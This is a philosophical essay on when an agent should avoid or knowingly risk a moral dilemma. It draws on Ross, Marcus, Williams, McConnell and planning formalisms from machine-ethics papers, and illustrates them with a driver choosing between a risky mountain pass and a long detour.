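# When to avoid a moral dilemma and when to pass through it

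## What is a moral dilemma, and how does an agent come to face one?

A moral dilemma is a situation in which an agent is morally required to do each of two things, can do either, and cannot do both. Examples go back to Plato, and most writers on the subject discuss what the agent should do once it is in a dilemma. But an agent that plans ahead can often see that a course of action may lead to a point where its duties conflict, so it can decide earlier whether to go there. It can avoid the dilemma, which usually means achieving less of what it set out to do, or go on and accept that it may have to violate a duty.

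A delivery driver has to get a van to a town on the far side of a mountain range. The road over the pass is short, but there is a small chance that the van will skid on a bend where two people are walking. In a skid, the driver could steer towards one or the other but could not miss both. The detour around the mountains is safe, but so long that the cargo may arrive too late to be of use that day. In one version of the case the cargo is insulin that a patient needs today, and in the other it is souvenirs for a gift shop. Most people will feel that the cargo makes a difference to which road the driver should take, even though the possible skid is the same in both versions.

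In a mild variant, the short route runs through a busy street, and the driver has promised a shopkeeper there never to block her entrance. If the traffic closes up at the wrong moment, the driver must stop either across her door or on a pedestrian crossing. Few people would take a long detour to avoid that, whatever was in the van.

### Duties that conflict

The word "duty" can refer to a single moral consideration or to what an agent ought to do overall. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) described someone who could prevent a serious accident by breaking a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose. The promise still counts, but for less than preventing the accident. Ross called a duty like this, which would determine what to do if no other moral consideration applied, a "prima facie duty". He disliked the label because it suggests an appearance that may vanish on inspection, whereas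 he meant an objective fact about the situation. Many later writers call it a *pro tanto duty*, one that counts in favour of an act but that other duties can outweigh. An agent's *all-things-considered duty* is what it ought to do once it has weighed every relevant duty. Ross had no formula for the weighing. On his account, the agent studies the situation until it forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more pressing than the rest.

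In the busy street, the driver has a pro tanto duty to the shopkeeper and a clearly weightier one to keep the crossing clear, so the driver should stop across her door and apologise afterwards. Similarly, when Plato's Socrates asks whether one must return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind, the duty to protect people from harm plainly overrides the duty to return what one has borrowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* therefore classes Plato's example as a conflict but not a *genuine dilemma*, which requires that neither of the conflicting requirements override the other. In a genuine dilemma, the agent does wrong whatever it does. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, takes "wrong" in a strong sense, as an appropriate ground for condemnation, blame or guilt. He adds that the less the word implies, the less it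 matters whether such situations exist.

Psychologists use the terms differently. In *Moral Dilemmas*, a survey of the psychological research, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane call a dilemma "genuine" whenever the reasons on each side are strong enough that a good person ought to feel torn, even if the right answer is clear. Their example is a soldier who leaves injured civilians to die because stopping would endanger fellow soldiers' lives. They call a dilemma "ultimate" only if every option is wrong, which is what philosophers mean by a genuine dilemma. The soldier's position still matters here because a planner has good reason to avoid it, even if the planner knows exactly what it would do there.

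### Conflict and uncertainty

Some choices are hard only because the agent lacks information. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the fight, but his mother lived with him and had no other consolation. Some readers think he merely lacked facts: he should have gone if he knew he would make a real difference to the war, and stayed if he knew he would make none. Others think the two duties were equally weighty and no further fact would have helped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a conflict "epistemic" when the agent does not know which requirement prevails and "ontological" when neither does. Everyone accepts that epistemic conflicts exist, but only ontological ones can be genuine dilemmas.

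A planner also faces an uncertainty that has nothing to do with ethics. The driver at the fork may know exactly how the duties would compare in a skid without knowing whether the van will skid.

### Do genuine dilemmas exist?

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory allows no genuine dilemmas, and a short argument supports them. Suppose an agent ought to do A, ought to do B, and cannot do both. If separate duties add up, the agent ought to do A and B together. If "ought" implies "can", the agent can do A and B together, which contradicts the original assumption. Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas therefore has to give up one of the two principles. Bernard Williams gave up the principle that duties add up, while others have given up the principle that "ought" implies "can".

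Believers in moral dilemmas point to cases in which the conflicting demands come from a single principle, because it makes little sense to say that a principle overrides itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will die, and both will die if she refuses. Opponents answer that Sophie's real duty is to save one child *or* the other, and that she does no wrong in doing so. This answer seems natural when two strangers are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one. Some philosophers find it less convincing when every available act is forbidden, as it is for Sophie and for the driver in the skid, where the duty not to injure people rules out both directions.

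The driver at the fork does not need to settle whether genuine dilemmas exist. If they do, a driver who takes the pass risks a skid in which no skill or goodwill can prevent wrongdoing. Ruth Marcus, a philosopher who believed in genuine dilemmas, argued that agents should arrange their lives to avoid them. If genuine dilemmas do not exist, a driver who skids will always have a permissible option. On both views, the driver who skids leaves a pro tanto duty unmet, and someone whom the detour would have spared gets hurt.

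### States, actions, paths and policies

Computer scientists who write planning programs have a vocabulary for choices that unfold over time. A *state* is everything that matters about the situation at a given moment, such as the van being at the fork, skidding, or safely in town. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state. It may lead to any of several next states, each with its own probability. A *path* is one sequence of states and actions. A *policy* is a rule that tells the agent which action to take in each state it may reach, including states it hopes to avoid. For example, "Take the pass, and if the van skids, steer left" is a policy.

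*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he has no permission to enter her house and take it. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits, and his regular delivery is two hours away, so a policy of waiting gives him a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's insulin at once, he has a 0.75 chance of living and she has a 0.25 chance of dying, based on the probabilities the paper assigns to the four possible results. These figures summarise all the paths a policy leaves open rather than predicting what will happen on any one of them. A planner has to assess the mountain pass in the same way, since most of the paths over it end with a safe delivery and a few include the skid.

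A *dilemma state* is a point in a course of action at which every available option violates some duty of the agent. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a paper on artificial moral agents, tests for one mechanically by listing the actions that comply with each duty in the current state and checking whether any action is on every list. In the paper's example, an agent has a duty to wait in front of a bridge and a duty to rescue someone who is drowning. The rescue requires moving down towards the water, which is incompatible with waiting. The lists have no action in common, so the agent is in a dilemma.

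*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) applies a similar test to whole plans. There, an agent is in a "moral conflict" if no plan open to it satisfies all of its values. The two tests can give different results, and the question of avoidance arises when they do. The driver with the souvenirs is in no moral conflict at the fork, because the detour breaks no duty, but the pass may lead to a dilemma state. If the van is carrying insulin, the detour may fail the patient, and the pass satisfies every duty only if the van stays on the road. *Passing through* means knowingly taking a road that may lead to a dilemma state, on the way to a goal.

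### Dilemmas belong to states, blame to transitions

Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, give a formal definition of a dilemma, which they introduce with two small diagrams. In the first diagram an agent has two actions. Left kills Alice and Right kills Bob. The second diagram adds a neutral action, N, after which either Alice or Bob dies and the agent does not determine which. By their definition, an agent faces a dilemma between several statements if two conditions hold:

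- whichever action the agent takes, that action guarantees the truth of some particular statement in the set;
- no smaller set of those statements has the same property, which keeps irrelevant alternatives out.

The agent in the first diagram meets both conditions, since Left guarantees "Alice is dead" and Right guarantees "Bob is dead". In the second diagram, N guarantees neither statement, so the agent can decline to choose and, on this definition, faces no dilemma.

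Naumov and Yew use the familiar principle that an agent is to blame for an outcome if it came about and the agent had an action that would have prevented it. If Alice dies, the agent is to blame for her death in both diagrams, because Right would have saved her. The agent is not to blame in either diagram for the fact that Alice *or* Bob is dead, because no action would have prevented that. The two situations are therefore alike in everything to do with blame, but only one contains a dilemma. Naumov and Yew build on this to prove that no definition in terms of blame can capture what a dilemma is. A dilemma is a property of a state and can be identified from what the agent can do there. Blame attaches to a transition between states, because it depends both on what is true now and on what the agent could have done a moment ago.

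This principle has an odd result when applied to the driver. On the move from the fork into the skid, the driver becomes blamable for being in a skid, since the detour would have prevented it. On the move from the skid to the collision, the driver becomes blamable for hitting this person and not that one. The driver does not become blamable at either step for the fact that *somebody* was hit, because nobody has been hit when the skid begins, and by then it is too late to prevent it. Yet that is surely the main complaint against a driver who took the pass for the sake of souvenirs. The complaint cannot be expressed by a principle that covers only one step back, so any account of when to avoid a dilemma has to include earlier steps on the path.

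The definition also differs from the moral one in what it counts as an escape. A driver who lets go of the wheel and leaves the rest to chance has taken action N. Naumov and Yew are interested in being forced to choose consciously, so for them this removes the dilemma, as does not knowing which action will kill whom. Under the moral definition, if the driver has a duty not to run people over, letting go of the wheel also violates that duty, so the skid remains a dilemma state.

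### Self-made and imposed dilemmas

A *self-made dilemma* is one that the agent faces only because of its own earlier act, such as knowingly making two incompatible promises. An imposed dilemma, such as the one Sartre's student faced, comes from the world or from other people. Many writers count a dilemma as self-made only if the earlier act was itself wrong. Some leave self-made dilemmas out altogether. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, for example, defines a dilemma as a conflict that arises "through no fault of a person's own". That definition is reasonable for a debate about whether morality is consistent, but it would be a poor one for a debate about avoidance, because the dilemmas an agent can avoid are largely the ones its own choices lead to.

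Rajczi (2002), in *When Can One Requirement Override Another?*, argues that how an agent got into a dilemma matters once the agent is in it, and compares two people who break the same promise. Alfred promises to phone Alice at five o'clock, but misses the call because he is saving a life after an accident he could not have foreseen. Bart foresees that there will be an accident and promises to phone Betty anyway, counting on the emergency to release him. Both should save the victim. The need to do so overrides Alfred's promise, so he fails in no requirement, but according to Rajczi it does not override Bart's. Bart could have avoided the conflict by not promising, so he is blameworthy for missing the call, much as a drunk driver is blameworthy for hitting a pedestrian he could no longer avoid. On this view, genuine dilemmas exist, but only for people who are at fault for being in them.

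The philosopher Thomas Hill took the opposite view. He held that morality applies to people as they are, often guilty, and requires each of them at every new moment "to act rightly from that point on". Someone who shares his view can still criticise Bart for making the promise, but that criticism leaves open what Bart should do when the accident happens.

The driver on the pass fits neither of Rajczi's characters. The driver knows of the danger in advance, unlike Alfred, but hopes the conflict will never arise and gains nothing if it does, unlike Bart. Rajczi's test is whether a reasonable and responsible person who was trying to act morally could have avoided the blame. In this case, the answer depends on whether a responsible person would have taken the pass with that cargo and that chance of a skid. On Rajczi's theory, then, we must decide whether the driver should have stayed away before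 we can tell whether the skid is a genuine dilemma.

### What makes a dilemma small or grave

The obvious difference between the shop door and the skid is that one puts a few minutes' convenience at stake and the other a life. For companies, the United Nations has an official measure of such stakes. The commentary in its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which Shift's *Pillar 2* reprints, measures the severity of a company's impact on human rights by its "scale, scope and irremediable character", meaning how bad the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether it can be put right.

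How to measure an action's cost depends on whether the agent is already in the dilemma. Naumov and Yew suggest counting the deaths the action is sure to cause above the unavoidable minimum, so four actions certain to kill five, nine, five and seven people have costs of 0, 4, 0 and 2. This suits an agent already in the dilemma, which can't prevent the first five deaths. For an agent still deciding whether to enter, those five deaths matter most, and leaving them out would make the worst dilemma look as harmless as the mildest.

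Whether a wrong can be undone can matter as much as how large it is. Plato's case is easy partly because the borrower can return the weapon later, when its owner has recovered. The driver can also make things up to the shopkeeper. The philosopher Lisa Tessman distinguishes "negotiable" requirements, for which some other good can compensate if the agent fails to meet them, from "non-negotiable" ones, whose violation causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit makes up for. The theologian Kate Jackson-Meyer, quoted in Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, calls a dilemma that involves great harm a "tragic dilemma." Running somebody over is grave by all of these standards.

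It also matters who bears the harm. Ross objected to theories that recognize only a duty to produce as much good as possible, because on those theories it doesn't matter whether the good goes to oneself, a benefactor, someone to whom one has made a promise, or a stranger. He also held that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them, since we do not generally think it justifiable to kill one person to keep another alive. The two walkers on the bend will not benefit from the insulin and have not agreed to the risk. If the only person at risk on the pass were the driver, or the patient who had asked for the delivery, the same probability of the same injury would be much easier to accept. But Ross was writing about killing someone outright, and his remark doesn't settle how strict the duty is when there is only a small chance of killing someone on the way to saving a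 life.

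## Is there a duty to keep out of moral dilemmas?

If the driver with the souvenirs ought to take the detour, there are two possible explanations. Avoiding dilemmas might be a separate duty, alongside the duties to keep promises and not to injure people. Or those familiar duties might themselves require the detour, even a few miles before the bend. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued for a separate duty in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980). Her main aim was to show that a moral code can produce dilemmas and still be consistent, and she arrived at the duty to avoid dilemmas through that argument.

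### Marcus's second-order principle

According to Johnson's *Purity and Tragedy* (2005), Marcus took her critics to regard a code as consistent only if it applies without conflict to every actual case, or even to every possible one. She thought this standard suited games. The rules of chess have to settle how play can go on at each point, and if they ever failed to, the players could drop a rule or invent one. Morality is different because our interest is in "doing the right thing to the extent that it is possible". The driver can't cancel the promise to the shopkeeper just because traffic has made it awkward to keep.

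Marcus borrowed a looser standard from logic, where a set of sentences is consistent if all of them could be true together. She proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is "some possible world in which they are all obeyable", whatever happens in that world. "Never block the shop door" and "never stop on the crossing" pass this test because in some possible world the traffic never closes up. A set of rules fails only if no one could obey it in any possible world, as when it requires the driver both to go to the town today and to stay away.

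A code can therefore be consistent and still produce dilemmas in the actual world. To allow for them, Marcus kept the principle that "ought" implies "can" but, like Bernard Williams, rejected the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two acts ought to do both. Two acts may each be possible without being possible together, and she held that "ought" works the same way. An agent who meets one of two conflicting duties has still failed to do something they ought to have done and could have done.

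Consistency of this kind may not seem worth much. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, gives the example of a criminal defence lawyer who must keep her clients' disclosures confidential and must also tell the court when a client commits perjury. The two requirements are consistent because there is a possible world in which clients never lie under oath, but knowing this does not help a lawyer whose client has just lied. McConnell thinks that critics of dilemmas also worry that a theory that allows them recommends incompatible actions, and so does not guide the agent to any one of them.

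Marcus also answered this, arguing, in Greenspan's (1983) summary, that a code adequately guides action as long as it contains a "second order principle" directing agents to avoid situations of conflict. The principle is second-order because it concerns the other rules rather than a particular kind of act. It requires people to arrange their lives and institutions so that those rules seldom conflict. The lawyer could follow it by telling each client, before the client confides anything, what she would have to disclose.

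This guidance is useful to anyone who still has time to follow it. It helps the driver at the fork, but not once the car is skidding, and it doesn't help a lawyer whose client ignored the warning and lied. McConnell's complaint still applies to agents already in a dilemma.

### Why Marcus thought that dilemmas had to be real

When two principles conflict, one response is to amend them. The driver might decide that the promise to the shopkeeper always contained an exception for heavy traffic. On that view, the driver broke no promise and has no particular reason to set out earlier next time.

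Marcus wanted to rule out this response. She held that however much one duty outweighs another, "the obligations to do each are not erased". The agent has still done wrong in one respect, and at least a little guilt is appropriate. She called dilemmas "data of a kind" and thought people should take them into account in how they live afterwards. Someone who feels guilty after a conflict should look at how it came about and try to prevent a repetition, without changing the principles. The second-order principle gets its force from the reality of dilemmas, because an agent that believed every conflict was only apparent would have nothing to learn from conflicts.

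Johnson objects that Marcus's reasoning is circular. On Johnson's reading, Marcus argues that guilt is appropriate because dilemmas are real, and that dilemmas are real because people feel guilt. Someone who doubts that dilemmas are real will also doubt that the guilt is appropriate, so neither claim can support the other.

Greenspan's objections bear more directly on avoidance. Marcus treats every conflict as a dilemma, including Plato's case of the borrowed weapon. Greenspan replies that it would be unreasonable for the borrower to feel guilty, "since he has done exactly as he should". She also finds it implausible that Marcus's doctor, who can save only one of two patients equally in need, is guilty whatever happens, though she thinks this is true of someone in at least one other case.

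If Greenspan is right about the doctor, the second-order principle cannot get its force from guilt. The doctor still has an excellent reason to arrange for a colleague to be on call, because otherwise a patient may die untreated, and that reason would be just as good for a doctor who never felt guilty.

Greenspan's own account of conflict also leaves room for avoidance without guilt. She distinguishes a judgment of obligation, which is about what the agent is committed to, from a recommendation about what to do. Two commitments can both be real even though the agent can't honour both. If the reasons for them are equally weighty, there is no particular moral recommendation, rather than two that conflict. An agent could accept this account and still plan ahead so that it can honour all its commitments.

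### The same precautions without genuine dilemmas

Earl Conee, Terrance McConnell and Alan Donagan all deny that an agent can face a genuine dilemma through no fault of their own. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, describes Conee as a well-known defender of the view that dilemmas are impossible. Even if no conflict forces an agent to do wrong, many conflicts still do damage. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, points out that people can reasonably regret losing something good even when they acted as they should, and can regret having had only bad options. Someone who would regret being in a situation has a reason to stay out of it.

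Philosophers on this side can derive the precautions from ordinary duties, without mentioning dilemmas. A duty to do something usually includes a duty to take reasonable steps to remain able to do it. The driver who promised the shopkeeper should set out early enough to miss the worst of the traffic, and the doctor should arrange cover. Someone who has promised to be in one town at noon should not promise to be in another at the same time, because the second person would be relying on an assurance that the speaker knows is worthless. The driver carrying souvenirs should not endanger two walkers for so little.

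McConnell's view even gives a reason for caution that does not apply to genuine dilemmas. He holds that when an agent seems to face a dilemma, there is usually something it ought to do, all things considered, but it does not know what. It may have to act before it can find out, and so it may do wrong when it could have done right. For example, if there is a right way to handle the skid, the driver has only about a second to find it and may miss it. An agent in a genuine dilemma does not run this risk, because none of its options is right.

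There may also be conflicts in which the reasons really are equal. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that such conflicts are possible but treats them as opponents of dilemmas treat Sophie's, holding that the agent's only obligation is to satisfy one requirement *or* the other. A driver who steers either way in the skid meets that obligation. Any wrongdoing must have happened earlier, when the driver chose the road, so the choice at the fork matters more on Brink's view than on Marcus's.

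Comparing two mountain passes can help show whether Marcus's principle adds anything to these ordinary duties. On the first pass, a skid would force the driver to choose which of two walkers to hit. On the second, a skid is just as likely, but the van would hit a single walker whatever the driver did. Only the first pass can lead to a dilemma, but a skid on either would injure one person. If avoiding dilemmas were a weighty duty in its own right, the driver should prefer the second pass even if a skid were somewhat more likely there. That seems wrong, because it would put a stranger in greater danger to spare the driver a choice.

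Marcus could reply that a driver who chooses a victim does a wrong that a driver who merely slides does not, and that this wrong is worth avoiding. Perhaps it is, and if the two risks were equal, that might be a good reason to take the pass with one walker. But it could hardly justify putting other people in much more danger.

Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, does not take sides on whether genuine dilemmas exist. He argues that moral deliberation must assume that every apparent dilemma can be resolved, although nobody can know whether this is true. He compares this to the assumption that scientific knowledge forms a unity, which scientists can work towards without having proved that it exists. If a dilemma can't be resolved, deliberation has failed in its purpose. An agent making plans would therefore have some reason to prefer courses of action on which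 its deliberation can succeed. But Cholbi says that the assumption is an ideal of reason and not a moral duty, so it could not be what obliges the driver to protect the walkers.

### Can a blameless person face a dilemma?

There is an older view on which avoiding dilemmas takes no special effort, because only wrongdoers ever face them. It goes back to Thomas Aquinas, and Donagan revived it in the twentieth century. Aquinas distinguished two kinds of "perplexity", his term for a conflict of duties:

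- Perplexity *simpliciter* is the predicament of someone who has obeyed every precept so far and now can obey one only by violating another.
- Perplexity *secundum quid* is the same predicament when it results from the person's having already violated a precept.

On this view, a sound moral system rules out perplexity *simpliciter* (dilemmas that arise without prior wrongdoing) but not perplexity *secundum quid* (dilemmas that result from it). If people break moral rules and things go badly afterwards, the rules are not at fault. Someone who never did wrong would never face a dilemma, and so would not need a principle like Marcus's.

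This works only if the earlier act is wrong for some reason other than the dilemma it leads to. If making two incompatible promises were wrong only because it causes a conflict, the theory would need a duty to avoid conflicts, which is Marcus's principle. Promises can meet this condition, because the second promise misleads the person who receives it. Taking a dangerous road for trivial reasons is also wrong whether or not the danger involves a choice between victims.

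An earlier wrong is harder to find in some other cases. Sophie and Sartre's student had done nothing wrong to bring about the dilemmas imposed on them. Another such case, in McConnell's 1978 paper, is Isabella from Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, who has done no wrong, though others in the story have. Her brother Claudio has been sentenced to death for lechery, and Angelo, who is governing the city, offers to free Claudio if she sleeps with him. As Claudio's sister, she believes she must do what she can to save him, and as a nun, she believes she must refuse.

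Small conflicts can arise innocently too. McConnell imagines two parents, Sally and Frank, who have each promised a daughter a Cabbage Patch doll for her birthday tomorrow. Neither knows about the other's promise, and the only shop in town that sells the dolls has one left. He uses the case to show that two people's duties can conflict even when neither has done wrong. A single parent who saw a full shelf that morning and promised dolls to two daughters would be in much the same position if only one doll were left.

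Donagan can deal with such cases by appealing to tacit conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that moral rules hold without exception because each rule already contains them. The promise of a doll might carry the condition that the shop still has one to sell, and Isabella's duty to save Claudio might extend only to means she may permissibly use. If so, neither the parent nor Isabella breaks a rule, and her refusal is permissible even though Claudio may die.

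This may save the theory, but it is of limited use to a planner. Donagan can promise people who do no wrong a permissible option in every situation, but that option may still be terrible for someone. The driver who carries insulin over the pass may be right to do so and still skid. The driver would then be blameless for the skid and have a permissible way to steer, but one of the walkers would still get hurt. An agent that does no wrong can therefore still face the conflicts it has most reason to fear.

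McConnell also came to doubt that self-made dilemmas deserve separate treatment. In 1978 he set them aside, arguing that if these were the only dilemmas, nobody would be tempted to call moral reasoning incoherent. Ten years later he argued that the main complaint against theories with dilemmas, that their directives conflict, is just as serious when the agent is at fault, since someone who has made two incompatible promises still needs to know which to keep.

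### A life without commitments

If fewer conflicts are always better, an agent could do very well by making no promises, taking no job and forming no attachments. Sartre's student would have had an easier choice if he had not been close to his mother. No lawyer would have to choose between her client and the court if nobody practised criminal law. Someone who lived this way might go years without facing a dilemma, but few people would call such a life a moral achievement.

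Marcus's definition of consistency makes the objection more pressing. It requires only one possible world in which nobody's duties conflict, and some of these worlds are bleak. McConnell mentions a world with a single inhabitant, a world where people live too far apart ever to meet, and a moral code that requires only that people remain silent and celibate. He is discussing conflicts between people, and concludes that a theory could rule them out only "at a price of simplicity so extreme as to be implausible". A person who avoided dilemmas by simplifying their life in the same way would make a similar sacrifice.

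One reply is that withdrawing from other people would itself violate duties, since many duties arise without a promise. Ross's list of basic duties, as Johnson reports it, includes gratitude, making amends for past wrongs and doing good to others. Somebody who left their friends and family to avoid conflicts would fail in several of these. Even a hermit might come across two drowning strangers and be able to save only one. The reply is effective against someone who already has commitments, but less so against a young person who owes very little to anyone and is wondering whether to take on commitments.

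For that person the better reply is that commitments are worth having. Johnson describes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's reading of Greek tragedy, in which "the peculiar beauty of human excellence just is its vulnerability". On this reading, people could guarantee their own goodness only by giving up the complications that make it matter. Buss (2022) similarly argues that our personal ideals limit both how coherent a life can be and how coherent we should want it to be. Someone who tries to be a good enough parent, colleague and friend at once should expect those roles to clash.

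These replies mean that Marcus's principle can't simply be to minimise conflicts. Suppose each serious commitment brings an independent 1% chance of a grave conflict. A person with twenty commitments then has about an 18% chance of facing at least one, and a person with none has no chance. An agent that cared only about minimising conflicts would make no commitments, even if the chance were one in a million. To choose more sensibly, it has to give some weight to the value of making and keeping commitments. Marcus could well accept this, since she thinks people should go on fulfilling their obligations while they try to reduce the conflicts. But the principle doesn't specify how many good things an agent should give up for a given reduction in conflict.

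Bernard Williams's work suggests that leaving some conflicts in place need not be irrational. *Ethical consistency* (1965) compares conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If two beliefs conflict, at least one must be false, so finding the conflict is a reason to give one up. Someone with two conflicting desires may have to act on one and still regret not having satisfied the other. Williams thought that duties were more like desires in this respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams*, he held in a later paper that rationality requires us to think that conflicts of belief can ultimately be eliminated, but not that ethical conflicts can. Someone who loves both the sea and a family ashore could end the conflict by ceasing to love one of them, but it would be strange to say that rationality required this.

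*Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) notes that Williams also stressed that moral conflicts are contingent. They arise from circumstances that could have been otherwise, but it does not follow that the agent could have changed those circumstances. Angelo might have been an honest governor, but that was not up to Isabella. And even if an agent could avoid each conflict individually, it might not be able to avoid them all. For example, a nurse will sometimes let down a patient if she never works late, and her children if she always stays when a patient needs her.

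### How strong is the duty?

An absolute duty to keep out of dilemmas is therefore not credible. If "ought" implies "can", Isabella had no such duty, because she could not have kept out of her dilemma. An absolute duty would also create dilemmas. Suppose that every road out of the valley has a dangerous bend, and that the driver would break a promise to one patient or another by staying put. Every option would or might then lead to a conflict, so a strict ban on entering conflicts would forbid them all. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* argues more generally that dilemmas are possible only if there can be an absolute prohibition on allowing something to happen. An absolute version of Marcus's principle would be such a prohibition.

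A duty that can be outweighed is much easier to defend. McConnell takes a similar view of moral theories. He thinks a theory is better, other things being equal, if it creates fewer conflicts between people, but that this is only one of many merits and the best theory will probably still create some. The same seems true of lives and plans. An agent that could achieve everything it wanted with fewer conflicts ought to do so, but if that would mean giving something up, the agent must weigh the loss against the conflicts it would avoid.

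The reasons to avoid a dilemma come mostly from ordinary duties. A driver should take more trouble to avoid the skid than to avoid blocking the shop door because injuring a person is worse than inconveniencing one. A separate duty to avoid dilemmas would not explain this difference, since Marcus's principle applies to both conflicts. If the duty to avoid dilemmas derives mainly from ordinary duties, its strength depends on which of them the agent might violate and how likely the violation is. That would justify leaving ten minutes early to avoid inconveniencing the shopkeeper, or driving many miles out of the way to avoid injuring the walkers when the cargo is souvenirs.

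Anyone who believes in genuine dilemmas can add that being forced to do wrong is bad in itself. How much weight this has depends on what the agent still has to answer for when it has done its best but left a duty unmet. The comparison of the two passes suggests that it should not count for much against other people's safety. It may count for more when only the agent would lose out by avoiding the dilemma, for example by turning down a job that it wanted.

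## What is lost when an agent does the best it can in a dilemma?

Suppose the van skids on the pass, and the driver steers towards the walker who has more room to jump clear. The walker breaks a leg, and no driver could have done better. The broken leg is plainly a loss, but it is less clear whether the driver has also wronged the walker. The answer affects how a driver at the fork should weigh the risk of taking the pass. If even the best choice in a dilemma wrongs someone, an agent has a reason to avoid the dilemma beyond the harm it may cause there. Otherwise, that harm is the only thing that counts against entering it.

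Even when an agent makes the best available choice in a dilemma, the unmet duty leaves *moral residue*, such as guilt or an obligation to apologize or make amends. Philosophers agree that dilemmas leave something of this kind, but disagree about whether it is evidence of wrongdoing.

### The argument from moral residue

Suppose Sartre's student joins the Free French. He will probably feel guilty about leaving his mother, and few people would tell him that the feeling is out of place. If he had stayed with her, he would have felt guilty about leaving the fight to others, and that would have been just as appropriate. But guilt is appropriate only in someone who has done something wrong. So the student does wrong whatever he does, and his dilemma is genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Williams and Marcus as the best-known defenders of this argument, and lists four things they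 must show:

- the agent feels remorse or guilt after acting;
- the feeling is appropriate;
- the agent would also have felt it after making the other choice;
- it would have been equally appropriate then.

It is hard to admire someone who feels nothing after such a choice. Sayre-McCord rejects the argument's conclusion but grants that the more easily Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter to appease a goddess, the more vicious he seems. We would also think badly of a driver who left the injured walker in an ambulance and then drove cheerfully to town.

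Conflicts with a clear answer can leave moral residue too. In *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, Lane (2025) discusses an episode of the television series *The West Wing* in which the US president orders the assassination of a foreign official who supports terrorism. The show's writers encourage viewers to think the killing is justified, but in the last scene the president is in darkness and distress. If his distress shows that he did wrong, then an agent can do wrong even when one duty overrides the other, as writers on "dirty hands" in politics have long held. A planner would then have to worry about many conflicts that are not genuine dilemmas. Gowans (1994) argues that the debate should be about whether wrongdoing is ever unavoidable, not whether some conflicts have no resolution. On his view, we have responsibilities to particular people, and violating one of these responsibilities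 can be wrong even when it conflicts with another.

Lane accepts that the president's distress is appropriate, but finds it incoherent to say that an act is both right, all things considered, and wrong. Lane instead explains the distress by a virtue that the philosopher Susan Wolf left unnamed, which involves taking responsibility for what one has done even when one is not to blame.

### Regret, repair and guilt without wrongdoing

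An army medic has to amputate a soldier's leg on the battlefield without enough anaesthetic. She will feel terrible about the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think she did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from Edmund Santurri and calls her feeling regret. Regret can hurt as much as guilt or remorse, but it does not include the belief that one has done wrong. We therefore cannot tell from the intensity of the student's feelings which of them he has. McConnell objects that anyone who insists the student should feel remorse has assumed that he did wrong, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. But anyone who insists he should feel only regret has assumed the opposite, so the question remains open.

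Apologies and compensation do not prove wrongdoing either. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise to help a person in need should make it up to the person they let down. In Simon Blackburn's example, a coach rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team. A decent coach will still encourage Belinda and give her some tips, even though the coach's duties did not conflict. Sayre-McCord explains that we can owe people an apology for disappointing their legitimate expectations, even if we had good reason. He notes that Adam Smith thought Oedipus was "piacular", meaning that he had something to atone for without being at all guilty.

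On this view, the driver should stay with the walker, apologise and pay for the treatment, because the accident has created a new duty of repair. A planner should take that duty into account, since repair takes time and money, and an agent that could make repairs but doesn't commits an avoidable wrong. A driver therefore has more reason to take the detour if getting the insulin to town in time would mean leaving the walker by the road than if there would be time to stop and help.

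Some people feel guilty, and not merely regretful, about things that were not their fault. When Darin Strauss was eighteen, a classmate on a bicycle swerved in front of his car, and he hit and killed her. The police determined that he was not at fault. He did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades. Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* compares this case with that of a man whose car flipped on an icy bridge, and who felt guilty when he learned that a firefighter had fallen to his death trying to reach him. Most philosophers have held that guilt includes the thought that one has done wrong, but Zhao argues that it can instead be a sense that part of oneself is implicated in something bad. Such guilt may be fitting even if the person doesn't deserve to suffer it, just as grief can be fitting although nobody deserves it. If Zhao is right, the argument from residue fails even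 if the student feels guilt and not merely regret.

But Strauss had no warning, whereas the driver at the fork knows about the bend. Residue is harder to interpret when an agent has chosen to risk a dilemma. The argument infers wrongdoing from the appropriateness of guilt after either choice. But a driver who skids with a van full of souvenirs ought to feel guilty whichever way they steer, because they took the pass. Their guilt is evidence that they should not have taken it, not that they steered wrongly. Residue is better evidence about the choice itself in a case like the student's, because he did nothing to cause the conflict.

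### When every option is forbidden

Greenspan thinks guilt is appropriate in some dilemmas, but not for Marcus's doctor with two patients. According to the PhilArchive abstract of her 1983 paper, the doctor has an overriding obligation to choose and, having chosen, does nothing wrong by ignoring the other obligation. Sophie's case is worse because all her options are seriously wrong, and she has no permissible way to choose one of them.

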